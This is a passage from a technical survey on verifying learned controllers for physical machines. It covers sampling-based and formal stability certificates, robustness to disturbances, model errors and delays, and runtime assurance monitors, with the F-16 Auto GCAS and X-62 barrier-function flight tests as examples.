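Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. This sum is also the probability of at most d − 1 failures in N tests when each fails with probability ε. Adjusting d parameters to the samples therefore weakens the bound as much as observing d − 1 failures in a fixed region. With one parameter, the sum is (1 − ε)^N, the same as for a test without failures. With eleven parameters, a million samples and β = 10⁻⁶, ε is 3.4 × 10⁻⁵. The bound holds for any distribution, and *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the required number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

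The scenario approach is hard to apply to a whole neural network because the network has thousands of parameters and training it is not a convex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) avoids both difficulties by applying the approach only to the last layer of the certificate network, which turns the problem into a linear program. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) instead uses bounds based on compression, which depend on how few of the training trajectories would suffice to produce the same certificate, not on the number of parameters.

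Independent samples are hard to collect on a real machine because each one needs its own run. For this reason, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, consider the approach suitable mainly for simulators. They contrast it with grids based on Lipschitz constants, which remove the violation level but typically need even more samples.

### Why a condition at most states is not enough

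A sample can be a single state where the analyst checks the Lyapunov condition, or an initial state from which the analyst simulates a whole trajectory. The two tests give very different guarantees.

Suppose a machine has one state variable x between −1 and 1, and let V = x². The machine moves towards zero everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.500001, where it moves away. The Lyapunov condition fails on only half a millionth of the range, so a million random states would all miss this interval 61% of the time. Yet every start above 0.5 gets stuck at 0.500001, so a quarter of all starts fail. Twenty simulated trajectories from random starts would have a 99.7% chance of revealing the problem.

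Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems*, give a linear example in which each step multiplies the first coordinate by 0.14 and the second by 1.35. Almost every trajectory diverges. They point out that changing the second factor can make the set of violations arbitrarily small. With a factor of 1.0001 and V equal to the squared distance from the origin, V increases in only 0.9% of directions. But the first coordinate shrinks so quickly that almost every trajectory enters those directions within a few steps and stays there.

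One remedy is to count errors by trajectory. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) count a random start as an error if their decrease condition fails anywhere along its trajectory. In the example with the trap at 0.500001, at least a quarter of starts would be errors. A trajectory that always satisfies the condition converges, so the error rate bounds the share of starts that fail to converge, provided the trajectories are long enough. They prove that the error rate falls roughly in proportion to k/n, where n is the number of training trajectories and k the effective number of parameters. From this they derive upper bounds on the volume of the region where the condition fails, and these bounds shrink to zero as n grows.

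Extra knowledge of the dynamics can also help. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) proves convergence to a small set even if V increases in some places, as long as those places have a small enough total volume. The proof bounds the volume that a tube of neighbouring trajectories must sweep out before V can increase overall. The allowed volume depends on the system, so a sampling bound alone can't establish convergence this way.

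### A learned region for path following

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026) applies both kinds of test to a region that a network has learned. The controller is not learned. It makes a vehicle follow a path by choosing commands that turn the equations for the tracking errors z into a stable linear system, dz/dt = Az. To compute these commands, it inverts a matrix that cannot be inverted when a unicycle robot has zero speed or a quadrotor has zero thrust.

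The team therefore defines an admissible set of states that are within the machine's limits and at least a minimum distance from these singularities. The basin here is the set of starting states from which the machine converges to the path at the desired speed without exceeding its limits. Because the errors shrink exponentially as long as the machine stays in the admissible set, a starting state belongs to the basin exactly when its trajectory never leaves that set.

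The estimate has two layers. The inner layer is a sublevel set of q, a quadratic function of the errors that decreases along every admissible trajectory. Branch and bound with interval arithmetic, applied to the box of allowed states, checks that no trajectory from this layer can leave the admissible set. Malik and colleagues call the layer verified rather than proved because the check relies on the accuracy of a mathematical library and on lowering the final level by 1% to absorb some numerical errors. The layer fills 5.4% of the box for a unicycle following a circle and 1.0% for one following a sine curve. For a planar quadrotor, the check took an hour and used 21 million small boxes, but the resulting layer is negligible.

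The outer layer comes from a value function

V(x) = γq(x) + Φ(x),

where γ is a constant and Φ(x) is the highest value that a penalty ψ reaches along the trajectory from x. The penalty grows as the machine approaches a limit or a singularity. Because q is known, the network only has to learn Φ. It learns from short simulations, using the fact that Φ(x) is the larger of two numbers: the highest penalty over the next τ time units, and the value of Φ at the state reached after them.

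The outer layer would lie inside the basin if, from every state between the two layers, the machine reached a lower value of V within 1, 2, 4 or 8 time units without leaving the admissible set. The team tests this condition only on samples. After training, it draws a million new random states and lowers the boundary value of V to exclude any violations it finds. It had to do this in seven of twelve runs. Only one number changes, so the one-parameter scenario bound applies. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the remaining violations fill at most 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ of the box.

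This bound doesn't measure how many starts converge, so the team drew another million starts for each case and simulated those inside the estimates until they reached the inner layer. Because that layer is verified, a trajectory that enters it needs no further simulation. The table gives coverage of the basin found by simulation, averaged over four training runs. The last column is for the four learned regions combined.

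| Case | State variables | Inner layer | Both layers | Best earlier neural method | Failing starts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 4 | 6.4% | 72.0% | 11.3% | 1 of 641,790 |
| Unicycle, sine curve | 4 | 1.1% | 83.4% | 4.0% | 1 of 815,296 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 0.0% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 1 of 135,702 |

Simulations with finer time steps confirmed all three failures, so in each case at least one of the four learned regions extends outside the basin. An earlier comparison with 50,000 reference states had found no such start. This is unsurprising, because at a rate of one per million, a sample of that size would contain none 95% of the time.

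The Clopper–Pearson bound puts the failing starts at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the box, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. The combined quadrotor regions fill only about 14% of the box, so up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of the starts inside them could fail. The team did not change any region after this test, so the bound is valid, apart from simulation errors. The simulations check the limits only every 0.025 time units, so they could miss a brief violation.

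On the quadrotor, violations forced the boundary value so low that even an exact value function would have covered only 46.8% of the basin. The random draw of the final million states alone also changed a run's coverage by up to 7 percentage points.

### When the machine itself is random

In all these tests, each start either converges or fails, and the probability comes from the analyst's choice of samples. But a drone in gusty wind may recover from a start on one run and crash from the same start on another. For such systems, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) defines the p-region of attraction as the set of starts from which the system converges with probability at least p.

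A Lyapunov function can certify part of this set without any sampling. If the expected rate of change of V is negative wherever V < c, except at the equilibrium, a trajectory from x₀ converges without leaving that set with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c.

The expected value of V cannot rise above V(x₀), and a trajectory that leaves must first reach V = c. The probability of leaving is therefore at most V(x₀)/c.

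For example, adding noise proportional to the state to the system dx/dt = −x + x³ gives dX = (−X + X³)dt + 0.5X dB, where B is Brownian motion. With V = x², the expected rate of change of V is −x²(1.75 − 2x²), which is negative for 0 < x² < 0.875. A trajectory starting at 0.2 therefore converges with a probability of at least 95%. To guarantee 99%, it must start within about 0.094 of the equilibrium, whereas without noise every trajectory starting within 1 converges. The noise must vanish at the equilibrium, as it does here, or the state would never settle.

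A test that runs one simulation per start cannot tell apart a machine that always recovers from 99% of starts and never from the rest, and a machine that recovers 99% of the time from every start, because both fail in about 1% of simulations. Repeating the simulation from the same start with fresh noise would distinguish them.

Some guarantees involve both kinds of probability. Kong and colleagues train certificates for random systems that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. If the certificate's conditions hold everywhere, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β from every permitted start, where β is now the certificate's minimum value on the unsafe states. Their scenario method shows, with high confidence, only that the conditions hold outside a small set of states. The success probability is therefore guaranteed only if they also hold inside that set. They applied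 the method to several systems, including at least one with ten or more dimensions.

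## Does a proof about the model hold for the machine?

A stability theorem is about a set of equations, so it applies to a machine only as far as the equations describe that machine. The usual theorem for a learned controller makes five assumptions.

- The equations of motion are exact, and nothing outside them disturbs the machine.
- The controller receives the exact state.
- Commands take effect without delay.
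- The actuators deliver every command up to their stated limits.
- The computer evaluates the controller and the proof in exact arithmetic.

No physical machine meets all five exactly. Small errors often do little harm because a strict inequality leaves some margin, but the ordinary theorem doesn't give the size of that margin. Stronger theorems do, though they usually cover a smaller region or reach a weaker conclusion.

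### A disturbance shrinks the region

Take the system dx/dt = −x + x³, whose basin runs from −1 to 1, and add a disturbance d that may change over time but never exceeds ε in size:

dx/dt = −x + x³ + d.

With V = x², the rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²) + 2xd. V now has to decrease for every allowed d, and the worst one pushes away from zero at full strength. The Lyapunov condition becomes

−2x²(1 − x²) + 2ε|x| < 0, which means |x|(1 − x²) > ε.

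The expression |x|(1 − x²) is zero at 0 and at 1, and peaks at about 0.385 in between. If ε is smaller than this peak, V decreases only between an inner distance a and an outer distance b.

| Largest disturbance ε | Inner distance a | Outer distance b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.946 |
| 0.3 | 0.339 | 0.786 |
| 0.4 | none | none |

The certified region shrinks from 1 to b on each side of zero. The conclusion also weakens to what control theorists call ultimate boundedness, which means that the state approaches the interval from −a to a but may never settle at zero.

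No other choice of V would give a better result, because under a constant push d = ε the state can rest at a, and any state that starts above b diverges. The interval from −b to b is therefore the robust basin, the set of starts from which the machine returns to the neighbourhood of the target under every allowed disturbance. A constant push of 0.4 drives the state away even if it starts at zero.

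For machines with several state variables, Wei and colleagues require

∇V·F + ‖∇V·G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x) whenever ‖x‖ ≥ μ.

Here the matrix G describes where the disturbance acts, ε(x) limits its size at the state x, and ω is positive away from the equilibrium. The radius μ plays a similar role to a in the example. For a simulated pendulum with μ = 0.3, the forward-invariant region covers 72% to 75% of the box of states considered. The disturbance in that test was at most 0.4 Nm, about 4% of the largest torque from gravity, so the result doesn't cover a hard shove. Checking this one condition took about nine and a half hours for the largest of the six systems, a robot arm with eight state variables.

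Input-to-state stability covers a whole range of disturbance sizes at once. It bounds the distance from the equilibrium by a term that dies away plus a term that grows with the largest disturbance. For dx/dt = −x + d, the bound is

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + max|d|.

The cubic system has this property only locally, for limited starts and limited disturbances.

### Errors in the equations of motion

An engineer can treat model error, the difference between the true motion and the motion the model predicts, as a disturbance. Suppose this difference is at most k|x|, so that it vanishes at the equilibrium. In the cubic example, V = x² then changes at a rate of at most −2x²(1 − k − x²). If k is below 1, every start within √(1 − k) of zero still converges to zero. Setting k = 0.1 reduces the radius of this region to 0.949, and k = 0.5 reduces it to 0.707.

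Wei and colleagues show how to compute such a k. If the model error changes at most K_x times as fast as the state and K_u times as fast as the command, and the controller's Lipschitz constant is γ, then k = K_x + K_uγ. The same modelling error is therefore more harmful to stability when the controller reacts more steeply. They add that the stability guarantee holds only with the same confidence as the bound on the error, such as 99%.

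The model's error often doesn't vanish at the equilibrium. A drone that is 5% heavier than its model needs 5% more thrust to hover, so a controller that commands the model's hovering thrust at the target cannot hold the drone there. At best the drone settles slightly below the target, so the right theorem is again one about ultimate boundedness.

If only a few physical constants are uncertain, the proof can instead show that a single Lyapunov function V decreases for every allowed value of those constants. When the equations are linear in the constants, it is enough to check the combinations of their extreme values.

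*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* applies this idea to a model fitted to measurements. The method assumes that the motion has the form dx/dt = AZ(x, u), where the engineer knows the functions in Z but not the matrix A. Noise in the recorded rates of change leaves many possible matrices. The method requires

2∇V·ÂZ + α‖∇V·Δ‖² + (1/α)‖Z₀⁺Z‖² < 0,

where Â is the estimate of A, Δ bounds the noise, Z₀⁺ is an inverse of the matrix of recorded Z values, and α is a positive number chosen during training. The last two terms together are at least as large as any change that the noise could cause in the first. V then decreases for every matrix consistent with the data.

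For example, let dx/dt = Ax + u, where A is unknown, and suppose each measurement of dx/dt is wrong by at most 0.1. Measurements at x = 1 and u = 0 give an average of 1, so A lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the controller sets u = −2x, then V = x² changes at the rate 2(A − 2)x², which is at most −1.8x² for every A in this range. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, because all the errors might have the same sign.

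This certificate depends on Z containing the right functions. It also covers only errors in A from noisy training data, not gusts or sensor noise once the controller is running.

### Models that hold only in part of the state space

A fitted model is usually accurate only near the data or the operating point. For example, engineers often replace sin θ in a pendulum's equation with θ − θ³/6. The two agree to within 0.1% at 30 degrees, but beyond about 140 degrees the polynomial is negative, while the sine stays positive until 180. In the polynomial model, gravity therefore pushes a pendulum at 150 degrees back towards upright. A correct proof about this model could certify starting states from which a real pendulum falls.

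The polynomial aircraft models of Chakraborty and colleagues have the same limitation. The basin of the simplest transport model covered the model's whole valid range, so the model's accuracy, rather than its stability, limited what they could conclude about the aircraft. The F/A-18 ellipsoids extend partly beyond the fitted range, so part of that result may not apply to the real aircraft.

If part of a certified region lies outside the valid range, the engineer has to choose a smaller sublevel set of V that lies wholly inside the range. Cutting off the outside part is not enough, because a trajectory might leave the range and never return.

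### One policy on two models of a pendulum

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a policy performs on a different model from the one it trained on. They trained two neural networks of the same design to balance a pendulum on a cart, one on a simplified linear model that leaves out friction and some of the rotational inertia, and the other on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment. Both succeeded in training. The first network produced similar trajectories on the two models, although on the detailed one the cart swung slightly past its limit of 0.2 m from the centre.

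The team then simulated 80,979 starts for 40 seconds each. A start counted as a success if the cart never passed its limit and the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second.

| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 (57%) |

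The first two rows describe the same policy and the same starts, so at least 10,265 of the starts that succeeded on the linear model (39%) failed on the detailed one. A correct proof of success on the linear model could have covered all of these starts.

The percentages do not measure the size of the basins, because the team drew most starting states close to earlier successes. A trial also counts as a failure if the pendulum stays upright but the cart runs too far.

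On the real equipment, the policy from the linear model failed in three of five runs without any deliberate disturbance. In the other two, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered from gentle taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

Xu and Tran suspect that the missing friction on the cart is one of the main causes. In a sensitivity analysis, this friction ranked fifth of 12 physical constants in its influence on the first policy's motion and ninth for the second. They did not retrain the first policy with only the friction restored, which would have tested the explanation more directly. The linear model leaves out friction, so even at the equilibrium its linearisation differs from the detailed model's. A proof of stability close to upright might therefore not carry over either.

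### Sensors, delays and actuators

The one-state machine dx/dt = x + u with the command u = −2x shows how the other physical assumptions can fail. With exact measurements and no delay, the closed loop is dx/dt = −x, which converges to zero from every starting state.

If the sensor reads x + n instead of x, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = −x − 2n. A sensor error of up to 0.05 can leave the machine up to 0.1 from its target. Input-to-state stability with respect to n gives a bound of this kind. The controller multiplies the sensor error by its slope, so a steep network is more sensitive to noise.

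Some machines measure only part of the state and have to estimate the rest. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* trains an observer, a second network that corrects a running estimate x̂ whenever the actual measurement differs from the expected one. The Lyapunov function then depends on both the state x and the estimation error e = x̂ − x, which doubles the number of variables. The certified region is a set of pairs (x, e), so a starting state that is certified with a good initial estimate may not be certified with a poor one.

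The method produced proofs for a pendulum with only an angle sensor and for a planar quadrotor that measures distances along six lidar rays. The quadrotor proof took 8.9 hours. Both proofs assume noiseless sensors and no error except in the initial estimate. The observer uses the equations of motion to predict the next state, so a modelling error affects the estimate as well as the motion. The quadrotor proof also uses a simple formula for the lidar readings. No such formula exists for a camera, and the paper leaves images to future work.

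Delay can turn a stable loop into an unstable one. If commands take effect τ time units late, the one-state machine follows

dx/dt = x(t) − 2x(t − τ).

The machine converges only if the delay τ is less than π/(3√3), or about 0.60. With a longer delay, the machine overcorrects and its oscillations grow. A controller that updates its command every h time units and holds it in between has a similar limit. Each update multiplies the state by 2 − e^h, so the machine converges only if h is below ln 3, or about 1.10.

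A discrete-time proof can account for a fixed delay by including in the state the commands that have not yet taken effect. A three-step delay on a quadrotor with twelve states and four motors would add twelve variables. Current verifiers already struggle with fewer variables.

Actuator limits are easier to handle. If the one-state machine can push with a force of at most 0.5, its basin shrinks from the whole line to the starting states within 0.5 of zero, because farther out the machine's own drift is at least as strong as the actuator's maximum force. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* cuts off the network's output at the limits, and *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* passes it through a function whose output stays within them. The verifier then checks the controller with its limits included.

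The hardware must still be able to supply force up to the stated limit. If a weak battery reduces the available force to 0.4, starts between 0.4 and 0.5 fail despite the proof. An engineer can avoid this by setting the limit in software to 0.4 and proving stability for that value. The proof then holds with a full battery too, because the controller never uses the extra force.

### Certified controllers on hardware

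The certified controllers from Wei and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and both of the methods just described were tested only in simulation. Detailleur and colleagues measured the balancing robot's position error in tests that all began inside the certified region, so their results are consistent with the certificate but provide little evidence of how much model error it could tolerate.

A more demanding test would start the machine near the edge of the certified region and record V along each trajectory. If V rises by more than sensor errors can explain, at least one assumption of the proof is false, even if the machine recovers. This test could reveal a modelling error long before the machine falls over, but a finite number of runs could not show that V decreases everywhere.

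### Errors in the proof itself

A certificate can also be false even for the model it describes. In the two faulty methods that Li and colleagues found, the controller gave the wrong command at the target. A verifier can miss this error if it doesn't check states near the target. For example, if the command of the one-state machine has a small constant error c > 0, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = −x + c, which rests at c instead of zero. V = x² changes at the rate −2x(x − c), so it increases only between 0 and c. If c is 0.05, a verifier that skips states within 0.1 of zero finds no violation.

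Li and colleagues prevent this by building the correct command into the controller:

u(x) = L·tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/L)),

where N is the network, L the actuator limit, x* the target and u* the command that holds the machine there. At x = x* the two network terms cancel, which leaves exactly u*. The engineer still has to supply the right u*.

Another error, in discrete time, is to assume that the machine stays in the certified region because V decreases. Suppose V decreases on every step that starts in a box of states, and the certified region is the part of the box where V is below some level. A single step might still take the machine out of the box to a distant state where V is even lower, and the proof guarantees nothing about the steps after that. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* notes that regions from earlier methods therefore need not be invariant,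 so it also requires the next state to lie in the box.

Software bugs have also affected published results. The same paper reports that the verification code of Wu and colleagues skipped parts of the box for the vertical take-off aircraft, and the corrected code failed on this system. Their stability proof for that controller is therefore invalid, although the controller may still be stable.

A separate program could catch skipped regions by checking that the verified boxes do not overlap and that their volumes add up to that of the whole region. Li and colleagues run their three levels of checking in order, from the one that needs the least computation to the strongest. If the verifier accepted a condition that an earlier search had already shown to be false, the contradiction would reveal a bug. But these checks all use the same equations, so they would not detect a mistake in how the programmer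 entered the machine's dynamics.

Some steps in a published proof may rely on sampling. Near the equilibrium, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses a quadratic Lyapunov function, which requires an upper bound on the curvature of the closed-loop dynamics. The paper uses the largest value found at densely sampled states, which could be too low. In its example of a magnetically levitated ball, the proof would still hold if the true bounds were up to 54% higher than the sampled ones. In its other example, a chaotic system, they could be about eight times higher. Underestimating the bounds is therefore unlikely to matter in the second example, but both proofs would need guaranteed bounds to be complete.

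### Rounding and tolerances

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. Near 1,000, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00006 apart. If V is close to 1,000 and rises by 0.00001 in one step, the computer may store the same value before and after. Rounding errors from the many operations in a network can also make the rise look like a fall.

Interval arithmetic prevents rounding errors from invalidating the proof if the program always rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. The true value then stays inside the interval. A simpler safeguard is to require the Lyapunov function V to decrease by a margin larger than the total rounding error, but this works only if the engineer has a reliable bound on that error.

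Verifiers also use tolerances. The one in dReal can cause only false alarms, but the verifier of Wei and colleagues can accept a condition that fails by up to a small amount δ. Their inequality includes the extra margin ω(x), so V still decreases as long as ω(x) is larger than δ at every state they check, and anyone who uses such a certificate should confirm that it is.

A calculation can also fail and return "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. When Wei and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their decrease condition, it returned this value for four of six systems and stopped with an internal error on a fifth. They counted these cases as failures. But a carelessly written program that rejects a box only if its upper bound is at least zero would accept a box whose bound is "not a number", because any comparison with that value is false.

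The controller on the machine must also match the one in the proof. Engineers often store a network's parameters with fewer digits to make it run faster on a small computer. They can either verify this rounded network or bound how much its commands differ from the original's and treat the difference as a disturbance. In the one-state machine, a command error of at most 0.01 leaves the state within 0.01 of the target in the long run. For a network with a steep response, engineers would have to compute the bound over the whole region, because a small change in the parameters can change some commands much more than others.

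## What guarantees would safety-critical use need?

Most certificates so far prove only that the machine returns to its target state. An engineer who has to approve a learned controller for an aircraft needs more, and a usable guarantee has five parts.

- **The property.** The machine might have to converge, stay inside a set of safe states, or recover within a stated time.
- **The operating states.** The guarantee holds for a certified inner region, and only under stated conditions such as a given speed or load.
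- **The disturbances and model errors.** The engineer needs to know the largest gust, sensor error, delay and modelling error that the guarantee allows.
- **The evidence.** This can be a proof, a statistical bound, tests on hardware, or a written argument that combines them.
- **The action outside the region.** The machine needs a planned response if it reaches a state that the guarantee does not cover.

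A convergence proof usually gives no limit on recovery time. To get one, the engineer can require the Lyapunov function V to fall at a rate of at least cV, for some c > 0. V then drops from γ to a smaller γ₀ within ln(γ/γ₀)/c time units. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², dV/dt = −2V(1 − V), which is at most −0.5V wherever V ≤ 0.75, so V falls from 0.75 to 0.01 within about 8.6 time units. The exact time is about 2.8, so the bound is conservative but usable.

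### Safe transients and barrier functions

A machine can do damage before it converges. The linear system from the training example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, always converges, but from (1, 1) x₁ first rises to about 4.1. If x₁ is a position on a track with a wall at x₁ = 3, the machine hits the wall.

A barrier function h rules this out. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the set where h ≥ 0 contains the permitted starts. The main condition is that h does not decrease at the edge of this set:

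∇h·F ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

By Nagumo's theorem, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the set to be forward-invariant, provided h and the dynamics are regular enough (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

The function h = 3 − x₁ is not enough to prove that the machine stays on the safe side of the wall, because x₁ changes at the rate −3 + 10x₂ there, which is positive if x₂ is above 0.3. The proof works if we add the limit x₂ ≤ 0.3. Within that limit, x₁ cannot increase where x₁ = 3, and x₂ is falling where x₂ = 0.3. No trajectory can therefore leave the set where both limits hold, so every start in it is safe.

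A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if one of its sublevel sets avoids the wall. For V = x₁² + 26x₂², the Lyapunov function already found for this system, the set where V ≤ 9 just touches the wall. This set contains the start (1, 0.5), which is outside the barrier set, but excludes (2.9, 0.3), which is inside the barrier set and has a V of about 10.8. The engineer can use both sets together because the union of two forward-invariant sets is forward-invariant.

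A barrier function proves only invariance, which does not imply convergence. Samari and colleagues explain that, for machines with random motion, a similar function can put an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Engineers also use barrier functions to correct commands while the machine runs. Take a machine that follows dx/dt = u, with a wall at x = 1 and h = 1 − x. A common condition is that h may fall no faster than αh, for a chosen α > 0. With α = 2 this gives

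u ≤ 2(1 − x).

The limit is 2 at x = 0 but 0.2 at x = 0.9. If a network outputs u = 1 at x = 0.9, a filter reduces the command to 0.2. With several inputs, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the permitted command closest to the network's output.

This method becomes harder when the actuators have limits. A car travelling at high speed one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but no command can stop the car in time. If the car's maximum braking deceleration is a, then at speed v and distance d from the wall it is safe only if v² ≤ 2ad. Few machines have such a simple formula, so engineers often build the safe set around a controller whose behaviour they already understand.

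### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance uses a monitor that hands control to a trusted backup controller before the machine leaves the region where the backup works. The learned controller, which Hobbs and colleagues call the primary controller, runs the machine the rest of the time. Let C be a certified region inside the one where the backup works. C contains no unsafe state and is forward-invariant under the backup, meaning that if the machine is in C when the backup takes over, the backup keeps it there. At each time step, the system works as follows.

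1. The monitor reads the state x and the command u that the learned controller proposes.
2. It uses a model of the machine to predict the next state, f(x, u).
3. It checks whether the predicted state lies in C.
4. If so, it passes the command to the machine. Otherwise, the backup controller supplies the command.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses this switching rule, which engineers call a Simplex filter, as a formula with two cases.

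If the machine starts in C, it stays in C. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the next state lies in C, or the backup acts, and C is forward-invariant under the backup. This holds for any learned controller, however large or badly trained, as long as the model predicts the next state correctly. An engineer can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof.

A sublevel set of a Lyapunov function meets both requirements for C if it contains no unsafe states. A ball inside the backup controller's basin of attraction may not be forward-invariant, because trajectories that start in the ball may leave it.

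The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it does so as soon as that controller's command passes the check, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the edge of C, which wears out actuators. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the machine meets a separate condition, such as reaching a smaller region well inside C.

For machines with many state variables, the engineer may be able to certify only a small region. The monitor can then simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state. If the simulated trajectory avoids all unsafe states and ends in the small region, the monitor allows the command. This extends the usable region well beyond the certified one, but the monitor needs a fast computer, and prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation.

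Hobbs and colleagues point out that, with this method, even the backup can be an unverified program. If the backup fails to find a new safe trajectory, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. That trajectory is safe only if the model was accurate and the surroundings have not changed in a way the model did not account for.

### Time to detect and switch

A real monitor takes time to read the sensors, run its check and switch controllers. During this time, the learned controller is still in command. Suppose the backup's certified region is the set where V ≤ γ, the delay is at most τ, and no permitted command can raise V faster than r. The monitor then has to switch by the time V reaches

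γ − rτ.

For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². If it continues at constant speed for half a second before braking starts, the monitor has to act 50 m from the wall. If the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² during that delay, the distance rises to about 57 m.

An overestimated region makes the monitor switch too late. If the engineer assumed a braking rate of 8 m/s² but the wet road allows only 5, then even without any delay, the monitor switches only when the car is 25 m from the wall. The backup brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

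The same happens with an estimate from a worst-case search. Suppose the closed loop under the backup is dx/dt = −x + x³, and a search returns a radius of 1.05 instead of the correct value, 1. The learned controller may then take the machine to x = 1.05 without intervention. When the backup takes over there, the state grows without limit in about 1.2 time units.

A low failure rate over the whole region gives little protection here, because the monitor switches only near the edge. Suppose the starting states that fail make up 0.1% of a disc's area and all lie in the outer 1% of its radius. This outer ring has about 2% of the disc's area, so about 5% of the states in it fail.

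Underestimating the region is safer, but the backup then interrupts more often than necessary. If it interrupts too often, operators may switch the system off.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path a recovery manoeuvre would take, and if that path meets the mapped terrain plus a safety buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

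In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements. The first was to do no harm, for example by not acting on data from a failed sensor, and the second was not to interfere with the pilot. In a 1995 study of when a recovery would feel like interference, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

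The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. Neither page has a date, so the difference may be one later rescue. AFRL also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The Air Force moved the technology to the F-35 in 2019. It is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

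These results show that a monitor with a simple backup can save lives in everyday use. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a network could fail far more often than a trained pilot, and in different states.

### Flight tests of a barrier-function filter

A newer system intervenes gradually instead of switching all at once. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. From the current state, the system simulates this turn and computes h, the smallest safety margin along the way, including a margin for completing the turn. The command sent to the aircraft is

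(1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Far from any limit, h is large and the pilot has almost full control. At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the system begins to intervene.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights, and in many of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot pushed first towards the ceiling and then towards the floor. In others, the system kept the aircraft out of closed airspace while the pilot tried to bank towards it.

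The team counts every test as a success, but the aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by fractions of a g. The system enforced this limit only by capping the commanded g-force. In the model, the g-force follows the command without overshooting, but the real aircraft has more complicated dynamics. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and leaves out wind. A slightly lower cap would probably have prevented the overshoot.

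The aircraft also oscillated gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. The guarantee did not cover airspeed because the system enforced no limit on it, even though an aircraft that flies too slowly can stall.

A human pilot flew all the tests. The theorem behind the filter also covers a neural network whose commands vary smoothly enough with the state, but a network might reach combinations of speed and attitude that the pilot never tried.

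*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight in which a network steers an aircraft back into formation while runtime assurance prevents collisions. The team would simulate every scenario first and test the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the network. A safety pilot would be ready to take over at any point.

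### A transport aircraft, part by part

To see what a complete guarantee would involve, suppose a learned controller flies NASA's small remote-controlled transport aircraft, and the backup is the simple controller that Chakraborty and colleagues analysed. Their proof covers an ellipsoid of states around level flight at 45 m/s, with a half-width of 36.7 degrees in angle of attack.

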